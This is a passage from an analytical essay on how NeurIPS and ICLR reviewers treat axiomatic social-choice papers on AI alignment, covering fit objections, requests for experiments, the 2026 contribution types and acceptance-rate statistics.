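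In the meta-review, the area chair described a long discussion, mostly about whether the results could matter for explainable AI. One argument was that a person who has accepted a set of axioms should want an explanation that uses only those axioms. The Borda scores would not be enough for them, because they would still need a proof that the Borda count follows from the axioms, and that proof is long. The counterargument was that people may not feel strongly about the axioms, and would then be happy with the scores and an assurance that the rule has reasonable properties. The area chair expected many readers with a machine learning background to have the same debate, and asked the authors for a more direct case that the results matter in practice.

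The two 2020 papers use the same style of reasoning, so a dislike of axioms can't explain the difference. It more likely came from what the axioms were applied to. Fitting a model to comparisons by maximum likelihood is common in machine learning, while explaining a Borda winner is not. Chance in reviewer assignment could also account for some of the difference.

| Paper | Tie to machine learning or AI | Reviewers who found it doubtful or unusual for NeurIPS |
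|---|---|---|
| *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014) | Statistical decision theory | 1 of 3 |
| *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (2014) | The voters are Go programs | 0 of 3 |
| *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* (2015) | Crowdsourcing | 1 of 5 |
| *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy* (2018) | Ensembles of classifiers, in the submitted abstract | 2 of 3 |
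| *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019) | None in the abstract | 1 of 3 |
| *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) | A standard fitting method | 1 of 4 |
| *Explainable Voting* (2020) | Explanations of automated decisions | 3 of 4 |

Nine of the 25 reviewers, spread over six of the seven papers, doubted that the work fit the conference. Most of them still recommended acceptance, treating poor fit as a reason to lower the score. NeurIPS accepted all seven papers, so the table can't show how often this doubt led to rejection. Authors cited precedents, the wording of the call for papers, or practical applications, or didn't address the objection, and no reviewer wrote that a reply had changed their mind about fit. The only reviewer who reported being persuaded, Reviewer 4 of *Explainable Voting*, was persuaded by the paper itself.

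The objection doesn't always come up, and it isn't limited to work on voting. The meta-review that NeurIPS posted for *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, also from 2020, does not mention fit. But another area chair that year described *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* as somewhat less relevant to the conference's core interests, even though the paper is about a problem NeurIPS itself has.

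### What the topic lists allowed

Authors could also use the conference's list of subject areas to show that their work belonged. In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the organisers defined the scope by that list and warned that they might reject papers outside it without review. They had just introduced a first screening by area chairs alone, so a paper that fit the list poorly could be rejected before any specialist had seen it. They also asked for at least an illustration of how a new algorithm might eventually be used in machine learning. A voting rule is an algorithm, so the call gave some support to a reviewer who asked Peters and colleagues what their results had to do with machine learning.

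The full list for 2020 has well over a hundred entries. An axiomatic paper on preferences could have gone under "Game Theory and Computational Economics", "Ranking and Preference Learning", "Computational Social Science" or "AI Safety", which are in four different branches. Authors chose one primary entry and could add secondary ones, and the organisers used these choices to look for reviewers. Neither social choice nor alignment has an entry. By contrast, SIGecom, the ACM group that sponsors EC, listed "computational social choice" by name in its 2020 call.

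NeurIPS has not added alignment to its list since then, despite the amount of work on it. The 2026 call has only 21 headings, and economics, game theory and AI safety are no longer named topics. Social science, previously an entry under applications, now has its own heading, "AI/ML for social sciences". The organisers say that the list is incomplete, so the missing subjects are not excluded, but a theorist has fewer named topics to cite when arguing that a paper belongs at the conference.

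The organisers have made the text around the list more welcoming. In 2020 they described an interdisciplinary conference for machine learning, computational neuroscience and their applications. They now include the social sciences among its fields and invite interdisciplinary work that doesn't fit neatly into the existing categories. Azari Soufiani and colleagues replied in 2014 that the organisers had asked for this sort of work in the call for papers, and that reply would be stronger today. The organisers may still reject a submission without review if they consider it irrelevant.

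### Whether naming RLHF removed the objection

The 2020 axioms paper and its 2024 successor by Ge and colleagues have only one author in common, Procaccia. Both papers evaluate the same statistical method against axioms from social choice theory. The 2020 paper was about decisions for a society, and one of its reviewers singled out the example of kidney exchange, where a ranking helps decide who receives a transplant. The 2024 abstract begins with RLHF and then describes reward learning as a problem of combining preferences. The authors' slides follow the same order, from AI alignment through RLHF and people's differing preferences to social choice theory. The theorists hadn't changed fields, though, since the preprint's main subject is computer science and game theory.

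NeurIPS accepted both papers and made the second a spotlight. These decisions do not prove that the objection has ended, since a paper can win an honour even when a reviewer doubts that it belongs, as the 2014 talk shows. By 2024, RLHF had also become a central method at the leading AI companies, so more reviewers had a reason to care how it treats disagreement, regardless of how the paper opened.

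A better reason to think the new application helped is that it changed the mathematics. The fit satisfied a version of Pareto optimality in the 2020 paper, but no longer did once Ge and colleagues computed the scores from features, as reward models do. A reviewer could hardly raise Reviewer 3's objection to Magdon-Ismail and Xia, that machine learning appeared in the abstract and then dropped out of the paper, against Ge and colleagues.

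## Requests for experiments, and rules on whether theory needs them

A reviewer who agrees that a theory paper belongs at a machine learning conference may still want it tested. This happened with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early game-theoretic paper on alignment that NIPS accepted in 2016. Its four reviewers disagreed about what the paper lacked.

### A game between a person and a robot

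The paper treats alignment as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from someone's behaviour, assumed that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. The paper proves that a person who knows the robot is learning can sometimes do better by teaching it.

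Suppose someone stocking an office values each box of coffee at *w* and each box of tea at 1 − *w*, and the robot initially considers every *w* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person orders first and can buy two boxes of coffee, two of tea, or one of each. The robot then places a bulk order for 100 boxes of coffee, 100 of tea, or, because of a discount on mixed orders, 60 of each. If *w* is 0.55, a person who ignores the robot buys two coffees, worth 1.10, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot infers that *w* is above 0.5, takes 0.75 as its best guess, and orders 100 coffees. These are worth 55 to the person, but the mixed order would have been worth 60. If the person instead buys one of each and the robot responds with the mixed order, the person loses 0.10 on the first order and gains 5 on the second.

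The paper also shows how to turn the two-player game into a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. Existing algorithms can solve small versions of this problem, and the paper adds an approximate method for larger ones. It includes a simulated test in which a robot learns to navigate a grid from demonstrations.

Reviewer 1 thought the model was new and could be useful, but wasn't convinced that it worked in practice, especially without real data. Reviewers 2 and 3 didn't ask for real data, but they called the results "quite straightforward" and not "particularly deep", a complaint Reviewer 1 didn't make. Reviewer 3 thought the improvement in the grid experiment looked significant and mostly wanted a clearer explanation of it. This reviewer also thought the paper's value depended on whether the game was a realistic model, and so wanted a motivating example long before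 page 6.

The complaint that the theorems were too easy called for harder theorems, but testing whether people teach robots the way the game predicts would have required data from real people.

Some of the other questions could also be answered without real data. Reviewer 1 asked whether the paper's coffee-supplier counterexample worked only because the person and the robot had different actions available. In the office example above, that is the reason. If the robot had the same three options as the person, it could copy the person's favourite, and teaching would gain nothing. Teaching can still help when the two have the same abilities but the robot starts from a different place, because copying no longer works. Reviewer 2 suspected that the grid result came from letting the person demonstrate only one route, which one more simulation could have checked.

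Reviewer 4 made the most serious objection, that the proofs of two theorems were wrong or unclear, which an experiment wouldn't have resolved. One of them reduces the game to a single-agent problem by imagining a coordinator, who gives the person a rule for turning their goal into an action. The authors wrote that the robot can simulate this coordinator. Reviewer 4 thought this contradicted the definition, since the coordinator's actions include directing the person. The objection looks like a misreading, because the robot only has to work out the coordinator's instructions, not carry out the person's share of them. But Reviewer 2 had noticed that the paper and its supplement describe the single-agent problem differently, so the writing was probably partly to blame.

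All four reviewers chose the confidence rating that meant they had read everything and understood it reasonably well. NIPS posted the reviews without overall scores or a meta-review, so they don't show how the conference weighed doubts about a proof against missing data.

### Axiomatic papers that include experiments

Some theorists have since tested their axioms on real preferences. In the ICLR paper *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a new axiom, population-proportional alignment, and a method that satisfies it, which they tested on movie rankings and language models. If 40% of people like an answer best, the axiom says the model should give that answer with a probability of at least 40% times some guaranteed fraction. A fraction of 1 means exact proportionality.

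Pairwise comparisons set only an upper limit on the share of people who like an answer best. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every other answer, so their share can't be larger than the answer's worst head-to-head result. Kim and colleagues' method gives each answer a probability proportional to that worst result. For the five people who judged three chatbot answers earlier, the worst results are 60% for *a*, 40% for *b* and 0 for *c*. The model would give *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40%, which matches the three people who rank *a* first and the two who rank *b* first.

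Kim and colleagues prove that with *M* options, no method can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its share for every possible population. They also prove that the axiom conflicts with always choosing an option that beats all the others, because a 60% majority would then leave the other 40% with nothing. An adjustable setting in their method lets developers trade proportionality for popularity.

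The movie experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Each of 50 runs drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings and trained each method on them. With 20 movies, no method can guarantee every group more than 10% of its share. At its most proportional setting, the new method gave the worst-served group 49% of its share on average, while RLHF and Nash Learning from Human Feedback (the NLHF of the title) both left at least one group with nothing. The trade-off was that the new method's picks beat a random movie in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF.

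A proof couldn't have produced those figures, because they depend on how real tastes are distributed. The same is true of the manipulation test, in which a group that misreported its preferences gained about 6 percentage points on average under RLHF, but less than 0.1 under the new method at an intermediate setting.

The language-model experiments are weaker evidence. In one, GPT-4.1 stood in for the people, and the two groups wanted answers with different levels of expertise. The worst-served group got 14.3% of its share from the new method at its most proportional setting, barely more than the 13.2% from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model. Kim and colleagues attribute the unclear results to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify the trained model's answers, and they describe the experiments as initial evidence that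 the method scales.

An earlier version of the paper already had both kinds of experiment and used the same movie dataset. Most of the visible changes are in the language-model tests:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset | 10,000 | 52,000 |
| How the groups differed | Expertise, informativeness, style | Expertise, style |
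| Model standing in for people | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | GPT-4.1 |
| Test with known preferences | None | 1,000 simulated people ranking ten colours |

The colour test is the most useful addition. The other tests need a language model to classify which group an answer was meant for, and it can get this wrong. The colour test allows only ten answers, all colours, so the researchers could read the probability of each one directly from the trained model. It also shows the trade-off between win rate and proportionality much more clearly. DPO's answers beat the original model's in 86% of comparisons but gave some group almost none of its share. At its most proportional setting, the new method won 62% and gave the worst-served group 8.8% of its share.

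Kim and colleagues also lengthened the appendix. The proof that proportionality conflicts with majority choice moved from the twelfth appendix to the seventeenth.

The two versions are not enough to tell whether reviewers prompted these changes. Qwen2.5 was a newer model than Qwen2, and the noisy classifications gave the researchers their own reason to add a cleaner test. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 listing of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* already mentions experiments on both recommendations and language models, so they were part of the paper before it appeared at ICLR.

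Nash Learning from Human Feedback appeared at ICML in 2024 with theory and an experiment. It treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce the answer that people prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven, so each answer loses to another. The equilibrium is to choose B seven times in eleven, A three times and C once, and no answer beats this mixture on average. The full method also keeps the model close to a reference policy, which would shift these proportions.

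The paper gives an algorithm whose successive policies converge to the equilibrium of this modified game, then adapts the algorithm to deep learning. A proof about the original algorithm doesn't guarantee that the adapted version works on a large network, so the authors fine-tuned a language model to summarise text. In the preprint's abstract they say the experiment will "demonstrate" the method's effectiveness, while in the ICML version they use the more modest "illustrate".

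Data mattered even more for *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026), because it made a claim about how people think. Cousins and colleagues used axioms to derive models of human decisions that allow for mental shortcuts. If the models had fit people's choices poorly, that would have counted against the axioms, however elegant they were. In a kidney-allocation task, the researchers found that the models predicted people's choices at least as accurately as earlier models.

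ICLR accepted that paper in the same year as the one by Hollender and Kraiczy, whose abstract reports theorems and no experiments. The results slide that Ge and colleagues prepared for NeurIPS 2024 contains only two theorems, one negative and one positive. So neither conference always requires experiments. Kim and colleagues also make a different kind of claim from Hollender and Kraiczy. They offer developers a new way to train models, which may fail on a real network for reasons that the theory leaves out. Hollender and Kraiczy mainly explain when the usual way of training violates an axiom, and a counterexample is enough to prove that it can.

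### When a request for experiments is reasonable

The best reason to ask for an experiment is that a theorem depends on an unchecked assumption about people or data. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes, among other things, that the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot and that the robot expects this. Reviewer 2 also found it strange that both players know the probability of each possible goal, when the person presumably just has a goal. An experiment with volunteers could show whether people teach in this way and how badly the robot does when they don't.

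Another good reason to ask for experiments is that worst cases may be rare. Xiao and colleagues set out to explain why RLHF performs well despite violating basic axioms. Given that it does, a theorist who wants developers to change their methods should have some idea how often the violations occur and how much harm they do. A reviewer of the 2020 axioms paper asked how often the axioms fail, which is a sensible question even for a reader who accepts every proof. Results can be much better than the worst-case guarantee, as in the movie experiment, where no method could guarantee more than 10% but the new method achieved 49%.

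Small numerical checks can also catch mistakes. The published proof by Ge and colleagues had an incorrect value in its counterexample, which a few lines of code plugging in the numbers would probably have exposed. Such a check takes little effort and is directly relevant to the theorem, but a reviewer who asks for "experiments" usually has a trained model in mind.

That kind of experiment often has little to do with the theorem. If a paper proves that a rule never reverses a unanimous preference, a test on three datasets can only confirm the proof or reveal a bug in the code. Simulated voters are especially weak evidence when researchers generate them from the theory's assumptions, because the results then mostly confirm that those assumptions imply the theorem.

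Experiments also take up space, so a page of results may push the explanation of a proof into the appendix, which reviewers may skip. A small experiment may not satisfy the reviewer who wanted one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* included a grid experiment, but Reviewer 1 still wanted real data, and Reviewer 2 questioned the experiment, among other things.

Specific requests are therefore the useful ones. Authors who are asked "Do people teach in this way?" or "How often does this axiom fail?" know what to measure and why it matters. If reviewers ask only for real data, authors have to guess what to measure, and the easiest guess is a toy experiment that nobody learns much from. Theorists who write that a result shows a flaw in current practice are making a claim about practice, so reviewers can fairly ask them for evidence from it.

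### The NeurIPS 2026 rules

NeurIPS took a position on this in 2026. In a blog post, *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) asked authors submitting to the main track to choose one of five types:

- **General** covers most submissions.
- **Theory** is for papers that mainly contribute analysis and proofs.
- **Use-Inspired** papers address the needs of a specific real-world application.
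- **Concept & Feasibility** papers present a highly novel idea that is too big to validate in one paper.
- **Negative Results** papers mainly help readers to understand a negative result.

Reviewers fill in the same form for every type of paper but interpret the criteria differently for each. Nobody, including the programme chairs, can change a paper's type after submission, and NeurIPS rejects without review any paper submitted under two types.

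NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its *Reviewing Guidelines* that "a theory paper shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments". A new algorithm in a Theory paper doesn't have to outperform existing methods. Authors who include experiments can use them to explore the theory and needn't compete on the largest datasets. NeurIPS's examples of Theory papers include one with illustrative experiments, so authors who have run some can still choose Theory rather than General.

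If these rules had applied in 2016 and the paper had been submitted under Theory, Reviewer 1 could not have marked it down for having no real data. Reviewers 2 and 3 could still have called the theorems easy, but NeurIPS now counts a rigorous new framework as a significant contribution if it gives researchers a vocabulary for studying a problem. Reviewer 3, who said the paper's main value was its new model, might therefore have scored it higher. Reviewer 4's objection would have mattered most, because correctness is the primary criterion for Theory papers.

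NeurIPS wants reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments until they are highly confident in the results, though it doesn't expect them to verify every line of a proof. This fits poorly with the review form, on which even a "fairly confident" reviewer may not have checked the mathematics carefully, though that is the most important part of reviewing a Theory paper.

The rule also can't stop a reviewer who would have marked a paper down for lacking experiments from marking it down for unrealistic assumptions or unclear importance instead. NeurIPS asks reviewers to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature, but a paper that brings social choice into machine learning draws on two literatures with different norms. Ge and colleagues assume complete rankings, which are normal in voting theory but may look unrealistic to a reviewer who works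 on RLHF. Authors would be wise to defend such an assumption in the main text.

### Which type suits an impossibility result

An axiomatic paper often proves that no method can satisfy a set of axioms, or that a popular method violates one. Such a paper could be submitted under either Theory or Negative Results. The blog post's example for Negative Results is a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues on the impossibility of satisfying several fairness criteria at once. NeurIPS acknowledges that the paper relies heavily on theory, but classifies it by its rigorous and surprising negative result, which the paper does not demonstrate empirically.

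| | Theory | Negative Results |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claims | Correct proofs | Proofs, careful experiments guided by ideas about the cause, or both |
| Significance | A new framework, or progress on an established problem | A change in how researchers approach an important question |
| Originality | A new technique, combination of tools or definition of a problem | A result that contradicts a popular belief |

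NeurIPS explicitly sets a high bar for significance and originality for Negative Results. Its example of a result that falls short is that a linear classifier can't separate classes with a nonlinear boundary. This is easy to prove, clearly stated and important, but it fails on originality because nobody would find it surprising.

Several results on RLHF differ in how well they would meet this standard. Kim and colleagues' proof that proportionality conflicts with always choosing the majority's favourite needs only two options and a few lines. It is a useful step in their paper, but it would be a poor basis for a Negative Results submission because most readers would expect it. The failure of pairwise majority consistency in Ge and colleagues' paper is also not very surprising, since the 2020 axioms paper had already found that the standard fit can violate this axiom. The Pareto failure is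 a much better candidate because it contradicts what readers would expect from the standard voting rules.

Theory would probably still have suited Ge and colleagues better than Negative Results, because half of their contribution is a rule that satisfies both axioms. Reviewers of a Negative Results paper needn't demand a remedy, so the paper would face a higher bar without getting much credit for one of its two main theorems. Under Theory, both theorems count fully, and applying voting theory to reward learning fits what NeurIPS says about combining tools from other disciplines. The same reasoning applies to Hollender and Kraiczy, who also pair a negative result with a positive one.

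Negative Results makes most sense when the conclusion is startling and the proof is short, because the originality of a negative result lies in the surprise, and a half-page proof isn't a weakness. A Theory reviewer may still look for technical novelty, and the comments from Reviewers 2 and 3 of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show how reviewers can respond to easy theorems.

Whether a result is surprising depends on the reader. Social choice theorists are used to impossibility theorems and may not be surprised by another. A machine learning reviewer may never have thought about the axiom, and so has no belief for the theorem to overturn. Authors who choose Negative Results should therefore state the belief at the start and show that people hold it. Many readers will recognise the belief that a larger reward model will fix the problem, but not the belief that reward learning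 satisfies separability.

A paper that introduces a new axiom could also go to the NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets Track. NeurIPS uses *Fairness Through Awareness*, a largely theoretical paper from 2011, as an example for this track because its main contribution is the definition of a new fairness measure. NeurIPS adds that the paper's authors could also have considered the main track, under General or Theory. By analogy, a paper that mainly proposes a way to measure how proportionally a model serves different groups might belong in Evaluations & Datasets. That track has its own review form, so the main track's instruction not to penalise theory for lacking experiments may not apply, and authors should check the track's criteria before choosing it.

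## Whether theory papers fare worse: what the numbers can show

ICLR's figures suggest that it accepts learning theory papers more often than other work. It is the only one of the three conferences that publishes enough rejections to make this comparison. NeurIPS has told reviewers not to mark theory papers down for lacking experiments, probably because some had done so, but that doesn't show that machine learning conferences accept theory less often.

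### Acceptance rates by area

ICLR accepted half of the learning theory papers in its 2024 round, against 31% of papers overall. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and compares ICLR's decisions with a ranking produced by the language model GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini judged papers two at a time, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn its choices into a ranking.

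| Primary area | ICLR's acceptance rate | Rate under the language model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |
| Optimization | 31% | 12% |
| Robotics | 32% | 56% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| All areas | 31% | 31% |

So ICLR is not generally averse to proofs. But learning theory, which studies questions such as how much data a method needs, is an established area with its own reviewers, most of whom presumably can read a proof and don't expect experiments. An axiomatic paper on alignment may instead be placed under societal considerations, where the rate was slightly below average and few papers are likely to be theory. The 50% figure doesn't show how such a paper would do there.

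GPT-4o mini's unfavorable assessments of theory papers would matter if reviewers used language models to write their reviews. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely machine-written. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini either was biased toward practical work because its training data contained so much of it, or couldn't handle the mathematics. It was a small model even in 2024, so newer models may not assess theory papers the same way.

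*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) also provides some indirect evidence. It found that ICLR papers with more equations tended to get higher contribution scores in 2025, as did papers with more tables. The researchers capped both counts at ten to limit errors in reading the files, so a paper with two hundred equations counted the same as one with ten.

### Equal scores and unequal decisions

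Acceptance rates may differ between areas only because the papers differ in quality. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, therefore asked whether papers with the same average score had the same chance of acceptance in every area. They took 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026, sorted them into topics by the wording of their titles and abstracts, and compared decisions across topics at each score.

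Overall acceptance rates by topic ran from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing 3D scenes. Xu and colleagues don't list separate rates for theory or game theory. The nearest topics they list are gradient descent, the standard way of training models, and bandits, problems of learning by trial and error which option is best. In 2026 ICLR accepted 34.9% of the gradient descent papers and 32.9% of the bandit papers, compared with 28.5% overall. Both topics were also above average in 2025. But many of the gradient descent papers are probably experimental. There were only 76 bandit papers in 2026, so chance alone could explain their higher rate.

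Among papers scoring about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. Xu and colleagues warn that this eightfold gap is an extreme, not a typical one. The comparison also pools six years of papers, although acceptance standards changed over that time. By Paper Copilot's count, accepted papers averaged 6.43 in 2025 but 5.39 in 2026, so a 5 was a relatively stronger score in 2026. Topics that grew sharply that year would therefore look favoured even if ICLR treated every topic alike.

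Among 2026 papers with a score of 5, the acceptance rates of two typical topics differed by about 6 percentage points, and the spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of topics was about 15 points. Some of that spread is luck, since chance would produce a spread of about 13 points if each topic had 100 papers at that score and the same true acceptance rate of one half. In a test that allows for chance and for changes between years, Xu and colleagues did find that topic makes a difference, but the effect looks modest. Across 48,800 papers and 146 topics, the test statistic was 180, compared with about 146 expected from chance alone (p = 0.028).

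Even if theory papers had a lower acceptance rate than other papers with equal scores, that wouldn't prove bias, because an area chair who has read the paper may know something that the scores don't reflect. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) faced this problem in *Bias at the Borderline* when they tested whether ICLR's area chairs favour prestigious institutions. Among borderline papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 points lower. If area chairs were holding these papers to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected ones should later have done better than accepted and rejected papers from top-25 institutions. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such pattern in citations or in four other measures. However, the gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had revealed the authors' names before the decision and only 0.2 points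 elsewhere, so area chairs may have been using the names as a hint about quality.

Someone could run the same test on theory papers. Measuring later success would be the hard part, because theorists and experimenters work in communities of different sizes with different citation habits.

There is some evidence that matching reviewers to the type of paper helps. The organisers of ACL 2023, a computational linguistics conference, did this deliberately. Xu and colleagues report that papers of the less common types, which had previously done worse at ACL, did better than the rest that year. Other changes between the years may have contributed, but the result is an encouraging precedent for the contribution types that NeurIPS introduced in 2026.

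### Which papers a rate counts

ICLR accepted 5,355 of the 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference, or 27.4%. Many authors withdrew their papers, often after seeing the reviews, and the organisers threw out several hundred others for breaking rules. That left 13,763 papers with a decision, and ICLR accepted 38.9% of those. Xu and colleagues excluded only papers that left the process early, which is how they arrived at 28.5%. All of these rates are correct. (A fact sheet from ICLR (2026) puts the number of acceptances at 5,357, a difference too small to matter here.)

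Using the wrong acceptance rate for comparison can create a false gap. If ICLR had accepted 30% of all the axiomatic papers submitted in 2026, their rate would be about 9 points below the 38.9% average for papers with a decision, but nearly 3 points above the average for all submissions. By coincidence, Jung and colleagues also report an average of 38.9% for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and they too counted only papers with a decision.

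Acceptance rates among decided papers can mislead even when the comparison is consistent, because authors in some areas may withdraw more readily than in others. Suppose two areas each submit 100 papers and have 30 accepted. If authors withdraw 40 papers in one area and 10 in the other, the acceptance rates among decided papers are 50% and 33%. Most withdrawn papers would probably have been rejected. At ICLR 2026, they had an average score of 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers, according to Paper Copilot.

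In Zhang and colleagues' data, the overall acceptance rate for ICLR 2024 is 31%, counting papers withdrawn after review as rejections. If their 50% rate for learning theory excludes those papers, it should be compared with an overall rate of about 40%, which is still lower.

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track papers in 2025, or 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That figure excludes position papers, which have their own track. Outsiders can't reliably break down the acceptance rate by area. Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their study on NeurIPS 2024 but found public reviews for only 268 rejected papers, compared with 4,562 accepted ones.

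The leak of names at ICLR 2026 also affected the scores. It happened during the discussion period and covered a large share of the submissions. ICLR soon received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, which made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores. The organisers restored every score to what it was before the rebuttals, froze the discussions and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would probably have ended.

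ICLR found that decisions followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. But because of the reset, the 2026 scores don't reflect the effect of authors' replies. Under the same policy, Reviewer 4's change of mind about the 2020 axioms paper would not have shown in the scores. The reset matters most for papers that reviewers misunderstand at first, which probably include many from outside the reviewers' field. The papers by Kim and colleagues, Cousins and colleagues, and Hollender and Kraiczy all went through the 2026 round.

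### How much of a decision is chance

Even a perfectly fair conference would make many decisions that a second set of reviewers would reverse. NeurIPS has measured this twice by sending the same papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In the 2021 repeat, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

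That may sound tolerable, but most of the agreement was about papers that both committees turned down. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, and they had only 99 in common. If *d* is the share of papers on which the committees disagree and *a* is their average acceptance rate, then the chance that the second committee would reject a paper that the first accepted is

$$\frac{d}{2a} = \frac{0.230}{2 \times 0.227} \approx 51\%$$

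because every disagreement involves exactly one acceptance. So about half of the accepted papers would have failed with the other committee. Committees choosing at random would have reversed 77% of each other's acceptances, which means that the reviews did carry information, though less than authors might hope. A rejected paper had about a one in seven chance of getting in with the other committee.

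These figures are averages over many papers. An outstanding paper would be accepted nearly every time, while the decision on a borderline paper is close to a coin toss. In 2021, NeurIPS told authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection, because it may reflect the review process more than the paper.

Honours such as talks and spotlights are even less reliable. When one of the 2021 committees recommended a paper for either, the other did not 88.8% of the time, so they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The spotlight that NeurIPS gave Ge and colleagues in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the conference had become more receptive to axiomatic work.

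Experiments like these take a lot of resources, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tried to estimate the same thing from ICLR's public scores for 2017 to 2025. Huang's statistical model separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper. The quality of the paper accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. Huang then simulated two committees reviewing each paper and found that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. In 2025, with four reviewers per paper, the second committee would have rejected about 34% of the papers the first accepted.

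This is lower than the 51% at NeurIPS partly because ICLR accepts a larger share of the papers that reach a decision. The model may also overstate how consistent reviewers are. When Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of decided papers, but the actual figure was 26.6%. Adding some randomness to the simulated area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%. Huang found no clear evidence that decisions have become more random as ICLR has grown.

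Noise of this kind also affects experimental papers, so it doesn't by itself put theory at a disadvantage. It could still be worse for small specialities, where a lot depends on whether one of the few knowledgeable reviewers gets the paper. In 2025 NeurIPS relied less on reviewers' bids for papers and more on automatic matching, because some reviewers had been acting in bad faith. The organisers thought this had probably added a different kind of noise. Bidding is one way for a specialist in voting to find the rare paper on voting among 21,575 submissions.

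Chance may also help explain why the belief persists. If every paper had a 27.4% chance of acceptance, about one in five theorists who submitted five papers would have all five rejected, even with no bias against theory.

### What a few axiomatic papers could show

Suppose someone searched ICLR's records for axiomatic papers on alignment and found 30, of which 10 had been accepted. The observed acceptance rate would be one third, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 51%. Thirty papers would be too few to tell whether axiomatic papers do much worse than average or as well as learning theory.

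Detecting a moderate disadvantage would take far more papers. If the true acceptance rate for axiomatic papers were five percentage points below ICLR's 27.4%, a researcher would need about 600 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher would also have to decide which papers count as axiomatic before looking at the decisions.

### Combining reviewers' standards

Noothigattu and colleagues open their 2021 paper with a complaint about reviewers who overvalue extensive experiments, and they treat it as a social choice problem. Reviewers differ in how they turn scores for novelty, technical quality and other criteria into an overall recommendation, and a conference could combine their methods into one.

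Say that reviewer *i* gives paper *a* a list of criteria scores $x_{ia}$ and an overall recommendation $y_{ia}$. The conference looks for a function *f* that turns any list of criteria scores into a recommendation. If one paper scores at least as high as another on every criterion, *f* must recommend it at least as strongly. Among the functions that do this, the conference picks the one with the smallest loss:

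$$L(p,q) = \left[\sum_i \left(\sum_a |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|^p\right)^{q/p}\right]^{1/q}$$

The inner sum measures how far *f* is from one reviewer's recommendations, and the outer sum combines the reviewers. Raising *p* gives more weight to the papers on which a reviewer and *f* differ most, and raising *q* gives more weight to the reviewers furthest from *f* overall. With *p* = *q* = 1, the loss is the total of all the differences.

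Nobody knows the correct recommendations, so Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't choose *p* and *q* by testing predictions. They used axioms instead:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, *f* gives it too.
- Efficiency: if one paper's recommendations, put in order, are at least as high as another's all the way down, *f* doesn't rank it lower.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can move the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting them.

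They proved that only *p* = *q* = 1 satisfies all three, assuming that everyone reviews every paper and that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores. Strategyproofness fails when *q* is above 1. For example, if two reviewers of a single paper recommend 0 and 1, the result is 0.5, but the second reviewer can raise it to 1, the result they wanted, by pretending to recommend 2. With *p* = *q* = 1, the result is the median (the lower of the two middle values when the number of reviewers is even), so it stays at 0 however much the second reviewer exaggerates.

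The failure of efficiency is stranger. Three reviewers give one paper 0, 1 and 0 and another paper 0, 0 and 0.5. When each paper's marks are sorted from highest to lowest, the first paper's are at least as high at every position, yet with *p* = 2 and *q* = 1 its overall score is 0.12 and the second paper's is 0.15.

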